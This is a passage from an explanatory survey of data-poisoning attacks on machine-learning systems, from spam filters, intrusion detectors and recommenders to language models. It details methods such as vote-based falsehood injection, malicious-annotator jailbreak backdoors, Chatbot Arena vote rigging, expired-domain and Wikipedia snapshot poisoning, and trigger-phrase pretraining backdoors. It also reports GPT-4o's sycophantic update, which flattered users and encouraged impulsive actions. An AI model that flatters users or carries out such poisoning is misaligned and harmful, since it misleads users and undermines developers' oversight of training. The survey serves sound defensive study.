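This limit assumes that the software keeps learning from honest totals even when it flags them. In the example, once the centre passes 120, an ordinary hour of 100 sets off the alarm. An operator who pauses updates when false alarms become frequent can stop the attack at that point. Kloft and Laskov report that this sort of rule greatly reduces the attacker's gain. But if the software discards every total it flags, honest totals no longer lower the centre, which stays near 160 even after the intruder has left.

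Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who always knows the detector's state. They consider this realistic for network monitoring, because someone who can observe the same traffic can compute roughly the same average. Users of a web service usually have to infer the state from what the service accepts and rejects.

### Spam filters

Some of the earliest experiments on poisoning used spam filters that count words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the percentage of messages it classified as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. After training on the altered spam, the filter treated some innocent words as signs of spam.

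Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made this a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

$$P(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter smooths each word's score, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a new message.

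In a filter trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, a word that appears in 50 of the legitimate messages and five of the spam messages has a spam score of 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.68, and the word now counts against any message that uses it. If the attacker's messages instead contain a word that already appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack does the most damage to less common words, such as names and technical terms, because they appear in few legitimate messages.

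An attacker who doesn't know the victim's vocabulary can put a whole dictionary into each message. Nelson and colleagues tested several word lists on a public collection of real email, with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. The more effective of their two realistic lists held the 90,000 most frequent words in a set of Usenet posts, including slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack messages using this list made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

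The attacker needs no accounts and doesn't have to falsify labels, because the messages really are spam and the victim correctly marks them as such. But the 1% figure counts messages, which understates the volume of text involved. When 204 attack messages built from the Usenet list made up about 2% of the training mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together, or about 86% of the total. An operator who checked message lengths would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

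A smaller attack can block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client by sending the client spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, 100 attack messages made the filter misclassify the target message 32% of the time when the attacker had guessed half of that message's words.

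Nelson and colleagues trained the filter once on the mixed mail, so they didn't test a gradual attack, though they assumed that an organisation would retrain its filter regularly, for example every week, on mail that outsiders could send. The SpamBayes results also don't carry over directly to a service of Gmail's size, because an attacker would have to send an enormous number of messages to make up one per cent of its training mail, compared with a hundred for an office.

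Spammers have instead tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups did this regularly, and he counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that the attack exists outside the laboratory, since it comes from the operator's own data. It doesn't show that the attack works, because Bursztein gives neither the number of accounts nor the effect on the filter. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so misleading one component would not necessarily have got the spam delivered.

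Spammers may have chosen "not spam" reports because honest users send so few of them. Zheleva and colleagues' data had 30,000 "not spam" reports a day and 1.5 million spam reports. At those rates, 10,000 false "not spam" reports in a day would make up a quarter of all "not spam" reports, while 10,000 false spam reports would make up less than 1% of all spam reports. Gmail's proportions may differ.

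### Intrusion detectors

Operators of large networks face the drifting-threshold problem with thousands of measurements at once. A detector has to distinguish the flood of traffic in a denial-of-service attack from normal rises and falls. The method that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. In a network, one such pattern might be the daily cycle in which many links grow busy together. The detector subtracts the traffic that fits these patterns and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

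An attacker can exploit this by adding junk traffic, called chaff, along the route he plans to flood later. If he adds it mainly when the route is already busy, he increases the variation in its traffic. When the algorithm is next trained, it finds a pattern that follows this route more closely, so a later flood leaves a smaller remainder.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues simulated the attack with data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. It missed about 8% when a week of chaff had increased traffic on the route by 4% on average, and 24% when the increase was 10%. This attacker saw only the traffic at his entry point. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested the limits of the method with an unrealistic attacker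 who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. With the same 10% increase, the detector missed 38% of floods.

The gradual version of the attack, called "Boiling Frog", spreads the chaff over several weeks, starting with a small amount. At the end of each week, the operator removes everything the detector flagged and retrains it on the rest, including the chaff it missed. The retrained detector tolerates slightly more variation on that route, so the attacker can add more chaff the following week. With traffic rising by 5% a week, a flood had a 50% chance of passing undetected after three weeks. Removing flagged data before each retraining did not prevent this, because the poisoned detector did the flagging.

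Rubinstein and colleagues had to generate artificial traffic for the 2009 tests of gradual poisoning, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. The artificial traffic was stable, which should have made the detector's task easier, so its failure is strong evidence against the detection method. It is weaker evidence of how an attacker would fare on a live network, where he would also have to plan for unpredictable traffic.

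Periodic retraining remains standard advice for intrusion detectors. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) explains that a newly installed application may produce traffic unlike anything in the original training data, which an outdated detector may classify as malicious.

A more recent paper, *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020), used data from working computers to study a detector that looks for one program launching another in an unusual way. For example, a word processor opening a command window is a common sign of an attack. Each of 247 computers counted its program launches over 24 hours, about 22.5 million in all, and sent the counts to a central server. The server combined them into a model and sent it back to every computer. An attacker who controlled one computer could therefore read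 the current model and calculate what to submit in the next round.

The detector scored each pair of programs by how often one launched the other, relative to how common each program was. It then sorted the scores into numbered categories divided at fixed percentiles, with higher numbers for more suspicious pairs. The obvious attack was to report extra launches of the pair the attacker wanted to use. When Kirichenko and colleagues submitted exactly the number needed under the current model, the attack worked in only about half the cases, because the other computers' counts had since changed. When they added 20% to that number, it always worked.

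Kirichenko and colleagues also made a pair look less suspicious without reporting it. Since the thresholds were percentiles, reporting many other rare pairs moved the thresholds and left the target pair in a lower category. In one test, 9,047 invented launches, about 0.04% of the total, moved a pair from category 50 to category 30 in a single update. The average computer reported about 91,000 launches, so these didn't stand out, and the researchers thought the change in the model could pass for normal drift. Moving another pair from category 40 to category 10 took 345,466 launches and changed the thresholds so much that an automatic check should have caught it. An attacker could presumably reduce that risk by spreading the change over several rounds, but the researchers did not test this.

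### Preparing a model for one bad update

Gradual poisoning normally does a little damage at each step, so an operator who tracks a model's accuracy may notice the decline in time. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until a single update ruins the model.

It relies on how one batch of data affects performance on everything else. If $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\beta$ the size of the training step, $L_{\text{test}}$ the loss on ordinary test data and $L_{\text{batch}}$ the loss on the new batch, then one update changes the test loss by about

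$$-\beta\;\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and reducing the loss on the new batch also reduces it on other data. During a preparatory phase, the attacker chooses data that move the weights to a point where the dot product is strongly negative. Training on one particular batch, which Pang and colleagues call the trigger batch, then makes the model much worse. The attacker also keeps the preparatory updates close to those that honest data would have produced, so that accuracy stays within its normal range.

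The main demonstration used a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. After 20,000 honest updates and 1,000 preparatory ones, its accuracy was 82.09%. One more update, on a batch of 100 unaltered images, reduced it to 27.66%. In the comparison run, an ordinary poisoned batch without preparation reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Users of an online service could not easily reproduce this. The demonstration clipped the size of the gradients, a restriction that Pang and colleagues introduce for federated learning, not for systems that simply collect users' data. In their online-learning tests, where the attacker could only make small alterations to images, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 11 percentage points, after the preparation had already lowered it by another 2 to 5. The attacker also needed the model's current weights and altered every image in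 every batch during the preparation. Pang and colleagues give an overall poison rate of 4.76% for the demonstration because they average over all 42 passes through the data. The first 40 passes were honest, and the rate in the last two was 100%.

The result still matters for operators who rely on accuracy checks, because two models with nearly the same accuracy today can respond very differently to the next batch of data.

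### Fake customers

Recommender systems often use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a person will like from the records of people with similar tastes. In a simple version, a bookshop predicts a reader's rating of a novel by averaging the ratings of the 20 customers most similar to her who have rated it. An attacker opens accounts, rates well-known books as many readers do, and gives five stars to the novel he wants to promote. Researchers call such accounts fake or shilling profiles.

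Suppose the reader's 20 nearest neighbours gave the novel three stars on average. If fake profiles that give it five stars replace five of them, and the rest still average three, the predicted rating rises to 3.5. With ten fake profiles it rises to four. A large total number of customers doesn't protect her, because only 20 of them count towards the prediction, and a fake profile with ordinary tastes can be a close neighbour to many readers at once. She is better protected if thousands of people have rated the novel, because many of them will resemble her more closely than a profile the attacker put together by guesswork.

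Other recommenders learn a set of numbers for each customer and each product instead of selecting neighbours. Fake accounts affect these recommenders too, because the training algorithm uses the accounts' purchases and ratings to compute the numbers. Products with few honest buyers are again the easiest to manipulate.

Continuous updating can make the effect of fake purchases outlast the fake accounts. Suppose 50 fake purchases lead a shop to show a product to 10,000 more people, and 2% of them buy it. The next update then includes 200 genuine purchases alongside the 50 fake ones. Even if the shop deletes every fake account, it keeps four-fifths of the new data in the product's favour. The 200 real customers may have been satisfied, so it isn't obvious that the shop should remove their purchases too.

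Attackers also use ratings to harm a product. Bursztein describes how a group of users from the message board 4chan tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in 2017 by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. He doesn't report how far the ranking fell. He also found a black-market post on how to use Google's feedback systems against a competitor. He advises operators never to let feedback lead directly to a penalty.

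Some recommenders now use language models to interpret product descriptions or reviews. This gives sellers another way to influence recommendations, because they write the descriptions themselves and can change them without fake accounts.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day, it had posted so much racist and sexist material that the company took it offline. Two days after the launch, Microsoft published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, in which research vice-president Peter Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He did not identify the vulnerability. A Microsoft spokesperson told the trade magazine eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter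 Rants*).

At least some of Tay's posts involved no learning. The student newspaper article *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016) reports that Tay would post any message that a user tweeted at it after the words "repeat after me". A program can do this without changing any weights, so these users were misusing a feature of the chatbot rather than poisoning a model.

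Tay also wrote offensive posts that did not simply repeat users' words. The day after the launch, Ingram's Fortune article *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) reported that Tay had posted offensive replies to users' questions, including a denial of the Holocaust. eWeek likewise describes an account that began by parroting users and later generated its own inflammatory posts. These replies could have come from what users had recently taught Tay, from its original training data, or from earlier messages in the same conversation.

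Lee wrote that Microsoft had expected Tay to get "better and better" through increased interaction. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that Tay would get smarter the more a person chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". That wording would also fit a system that kept separate notes on each user and never changed the shared model. Neither statement shows what Tay stored or whether its weights changed during its first day.

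Tay often appears in lists of poisoning attacks, including Maaroof's, but there is little public evidence that it was poisoned. Microsoft's account establishes that a coordinated group with only ordinary Twitter access made the chatbot publish abuse within 24 hours, but not whether the group changed what the model had learned. Stronger evidence of poisoning would be a record of the model before and after, together with unprompted abusive replies, in new conversations, on subjects that other users had pushed earlier.

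## Votes and ratings that train language models

It is unclear whether Tay's users changed its weights, but training on users' reactions is documented for later chatbots. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, lists the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that any user can give ChatGPT's answers among the signals the company uses to train its models.

### From a thumbs-up to a weight update

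A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model's weights determine a probability for every possible token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Preference training raises this probability for highly rated answers.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method that can learn from single ratings. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a rating $f$, which is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, its loss is

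$$L = 1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the current weights, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the weights from before this round of training. Their log ratio $r$ is positive if the answer has become more probable. The term $z_0(x)$ is the average of $r$ over the answers the model would now give to that prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the effect of further votes levels off.

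Before the first update the two copies are identical, so $r$ and $z_0$ are zero and the loss is one half. Training lowers the loss by making the answer more probable after a thumbs-up, which raises $r$, and less probable after a thumbs-down. If $z_0$ stays near zero, the loss after a thumbs-up falls at a rate of $\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$ as $r$ increases. With $\beta = 0.1$, that rate is 0.025 at first and still 0.020 when the answer is 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start. The hundredth vote for the same claim can therefore have almost as much effect as the first, as long as the answer is still far from certain.

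A rating applies to every token in the answer. If a user likes a clear explanation that contains a false figure, the thumbs-up reinforces the figure too.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss falls as $r$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $r$ for the rejected one.

### Poisoning with prompts and votes

Developers had reasons to consider this channel safe. Users don't write the answers, so an attacker cannot simply submit a false statement and rate it highly. One person's votes are a tiny share of the total. Many researchers believed that preference training changes a model's tone, its style and how often it refuses requests, but not its factual knowledge.

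A team at MIT tested these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*, with an attacker who can choose only prompts and votes. The attacker can reward a false statement only after the model produces it, so he asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one. He gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one and a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. In a stronger version, he adds the question whose answer he wants to change to the prompt, so that training links the false statement to that question.

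A simplified case shows why the attack works best when the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Suppose the model can give only those two answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker can upvote the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a share $p$ of his attempts. Each upvote raises the log-odds of the false answer by an amount proportional to $1-p$, because there is little left to gain when the model already gives that answer almost every time. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$.

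Real models came fairly close to this. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the false statement in 43% of trials. The two open models in the study have about seven billion weights each. Qwen 2.5 gave the statement in 47% of trials and Zephyr in 68%.

The researchers then built training sets that simulated the resulting logs. The standard set had 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They tested the trained model with two-option multiple-choice questions and with open questions, whose answers another language model judged. The main results are for Zephyr.

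| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice tests | Result in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before) | Failed with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Failed with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| An insecure setting in computer code | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal, training with DPO | 11% | 5% |

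The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so an operator who relied on such tests would have had no warning.

Diluting poisoned examples with ordinary ones gave less protection than developers had assumed. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, as researchers have also found for the text used in a model's initial training. *LLM Hypnosis* attributes this to the poisoned examples all pushing the weights in the same direction, while feedback on other subjects hardly counteracts them. The rare signal used by Hardt and colleagues' résumé writers had the same advantage.

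Preference training can evidently change what a model states as fact as well as its style, at least if the attacker can write the answers. In a separate test, the researchers dropped the restrictions on the attacker and wrote the false answers directly into the training data. With 200 such examples, the model asserted the falsehood in 93% of its open-ended answers.

### Choosing a falsehood and stating one

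An ordinary user can submit prompts and votes but can't write the answers, and under that limit the same attack mostly failed on open questions. The model fell back on what it had learned before, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test, false claims appeared in 16% of answers when half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, but an attacker who supplies half of all feedback is no longer a small minority.

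The two tests give different results because a multiple-choice question compares two given statements, while an open question lets the model say anything. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the true sentence ends up at one in twenty thousand. The model will choose the false sentence when it has to pick one of the two, but will almost never write it in answer to an open question. DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of two answers, so training can succeed while both remain improbable.

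*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The attacker wanted the models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, the models gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they wrote such answers to new prompts much less consistently.

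Insecure code was the exception. The setting turns off a program's check that it is connected to the real website, and Zephyr had already learned it from ordinary programming examples. The votes only had to make Zephyr use the setting more often, whereas for the invented animal they had to make it state something that nothing else in its training supported. This makes the code result more worrying, since a programmer may copy a working answer without noticing the setting.

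The evidence on DPO is thin. *LLM Hypnosis* describes its effects as comparable to those of KTO, but the DPO figure of 11% is far below KTO's 51% and 65%. The false-news result also started from a high baseline, because Zephyr chose the false headline a third of the time before poisoning. All the training used small open models and simulated logs. The study did not test a commercial developer's pipeline, so it is not known how many of the 200 votes would have reached the training set of a product like ChatGPT.

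### An attacker among the annotators

Earlier work assumed an attacker with more influence over the training data than a user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator, one of the people a developer recruits to write prompts and compare answers. All of an annotator's labels go into the training data, whereas a user's vote may never be used.

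The developer in this study uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has an extra stage between the ratings and the chatbot. The developer first trains a *reward model*, a separate network that gives any answer a score $R(x,y)$. For each pair that an annotator has compared, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to obtain higher scores.

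The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the chatbot comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. He writes harmful prompts that include the word and labels the more harmful of the two answers to each prompt as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack with a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

The reward model was easier to corrupt than the chatbot. After training on clean data, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs. When 0.5% of the comparisons (212) were poisoned, that fell to 42.5% with the secret word present and stayed at about 74% without it. The backdoor appeared in the chatbot only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, though 3% was enough if the second stage of training ran twice as long or the attacker concentrated on one topic, such as murder.

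The second stage is harder to poison because the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers. A corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot writes one. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest annotators often disagree. They consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker, and even that figure holds only if the developer doesn't check the labels and uses the same prompts in both stages.

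Once established, the backdoor also worked on harmful requests and topics that the attacker had never included. When the chatbot was trained directly on the same poisoned answers, without a reward model, the backdoor did not generalize as widely. Using a reward model therefore made the attack harder to carry out, but a successful attack affected a wider range of requests.

The user in *LLM Hypnosis* needed about a tenth as many poisoned examples, though they made up a larger share of the standard training set. His goal was also much narrower, to promote one claim or coding habit, and the training used his votes directly, without a reward model.

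*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can reverse votes in an existing data set but can't add prompts or answers. It notes that votes give an attacker less control than numerical rewards do, because each vote records only which answer won and its effect on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict.

### How users' approval changed GPT-4o

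In April 2025, ratings contributed to an unwanted change in ChatGPT, with no known attacker. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which needed no retraining, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

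OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

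A small shift in the weighting can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on the signal from users. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer comes out 0.10 behind. If each signal has half, it comes out 0.05 ahead, and training makes the model more flattering. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

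The usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, but none of those that decided on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company put more trust in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Such trials are a weak safeguard against poisoned or misleading ratings because their measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well.

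The episode shows that ratings influence the weights of a major commercial model and can help change its behaviour for everyone. It is weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning, because the ratings came from ChatGPT's users generally, most of whom were presumably reporting what they liked. A small coordinated group would have had far less influence. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift the ratings caused.

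Other developers give users' votes a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The team also built models to predict how users would react, but found the underlying data noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two of these predictions, and only to select answers for further training: whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

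An attacker would face other obstacles in Meta's pipeline. The pipeline removes prompts that closely resemble one another, which would probably eliminate many of the near-identical prompts in an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*. It also limits any one character to 3% of the selected conversations. The attacker's remaining votes would affect the chatbot only by changing what the prediction model learns about thumbs-up reactions in general, and that model learns from a service with millions of interactions.

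Even sincere praise can be a poor guide for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' reactions in two large collections of chats, such as "Great job!" or a request to fix an error. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one collection, many of these prompts came from people who were trying to get around the model's restrictions and praised it when it complied. A developer who trained on all praised answers would reward the model for violating its restrictions.

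Praise was also rare in the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, where most of the feedback was negative. When honest praise is rare, a given amount of false praise makes up a larger share of all praise, as with false "not spam" reports in Gmail.

### Rigging a chatbot ranking

Votes also determine how chatbots rank. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. A high rank brings valuable publicity, and developers use such rankings to evaluate and design new models.

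The site fits a score $s$ to each chatbot so that the scores explain the votes as well as possible, using the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

This is essentially the reward model's formula, with one score per chatbot instead of one per answer. The scores are learned from votes, so rigging the ranking is small-scale poisoning, although it doesn't change the chatbots themselves.

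If a chatbot has won half of its 20,000 contests, 700 extra wins raise its win rate to 51.7%. If its opponents' scores stay the same, its own score rises by about 12 points, enough to overtake a rival 10 points ahead.

An attacker has to recognise the target model's answers, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this isn't difficult for an attacker who chooses the prompts, since a simple classifier that counts words identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes for the target whenever he recognises it and otherwise abstains.

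| Change in rank | Votes the chatbot already had | Rigged votes needed | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker has to submit about 65 prompts for every vote he casts, because the ranking includes about 130 chatbots and any one of them appears in only about 1.5% of contests. Low-ranked chatbots are easier to move up or down the ranking because they have fewer honest votes.

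Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also raise a chatbot's rank by voting in contests between other chatbots. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two chatbots can affect a third. If the target has won half its contests against chatbot B, votes that raise B's score also raise the target's, because the target has matched a higher-rated opponent. Votes against the chatbot ranked just above the target help too. In their simulations, 20,000 rigged votes moved the target up by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. The strategy gained five or six places even when the target never appeared.

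These figures come from simulations. According to the first study, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. The site already had some protection against automated voting. Without that protection, the main expense would have been about $440 to build the classifier, but account limits and vote filtering can make the attack more expensive.

A few votes can decide which chatbot ranks first, even if nobody rigs the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated which votes most influenced the ranking, using an approximation similar to the one that predicts the effect of a single training example. When they removed those votes and recalculated the scores exactly, dropping just 0.003% of the votes changed which chatbot came first. This is a worst case, and it depends on a narrow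 gap between the leaders. The ranking from MT-bench, where experts compare answers to carefully written prompts, was notably more robust.

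## Public writing that ends up in training data

Blog posts, forum answers and other public writing enter a chatbot's training well before ratings do, during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. A single page has to get through several steps before it can influence the model, and even then its influence is very small.

### From a web page to a model

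A program called a crawler follows links and stores a copy of each page it visits. Some organisations, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, regularly release snapshots of their whole databases for others to use. The developer filters the text to remove spam and other low-quality pages, deletes duplicates and trains the model on what is left. *Post-training*, which includes preference training, then turns the model into an assistant.

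| Step | How poison gets through | How poison gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The attacker publishes pages, edits a wiki or buys an abandoned site | The crawler never visits, or a moderator removes the text first |
| Filtering | The text reads like ordinary prose | The text looks like junk, or the developer distrusts the site |
| Deduplication | Every page has different wording | The attacker posted the same text many times |
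| Pretraining | Enough pages remain for the model to learn the pattern | Too few remain, or later clean text weakens the pattern |
| Post-training | The new examples don't touch the planted behaviour | The new examples correct it |

The losses at each stage of data collection multiply. If the crawler finds half of an attacker's pages, the filter keeps a fifth of those, and deduplication keeps four-fifths of what remains, 8% of the pages reach the training set. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would therefore have to publish 3,125.

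Researchers who study poisoned pretraining often put the poison directly into a finished dataset, skipping the steps by which it would get there. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same, but it cites work from the same year by Victoria Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can enter realistic crawling pipelines.

### Buying part of a dataset for $60

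An attacker who publishes a page can't be sure that anyone will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways to be sure.

Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Users download the pictures themselves, often years later, and the pictures can change in the meantime. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can take over the name and put a new picture at the old address, which the list still pairs with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the later user see different data.

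Researchers measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres failed in both May and August 2022, and as buyable if a registrar then offered it for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 40,000 or 70,000 images respectively.

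Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks often needed to poison only 0.01% of the data, but in some of them the attacker could also write the captions. The buyer of an expired domain cannot change the captions already on the list, though he can choose domains whose captions suit him.

Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method, because volunteers reverse vandalism within minutes on average, so a randomly timed edit would rarely end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed, documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and edit it just before. Volunteers would then correct the article, but the edit would remain in the snapshot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that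 an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for pretraining.

The $60 price dates from before Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks. With these checks, the list includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so the downloader can reject a file that has changed. The checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture. In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

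### The 250-document experiment

Even 0.01% of a large language model's training data can be an enormous amount of text. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If the assumption were right, larger models would be safer because attackers couldn't write enough text.

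Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

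The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

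They measured gibberish by its *perplexity*. If a model writes $n$ tokens and had given the $i$-th one probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

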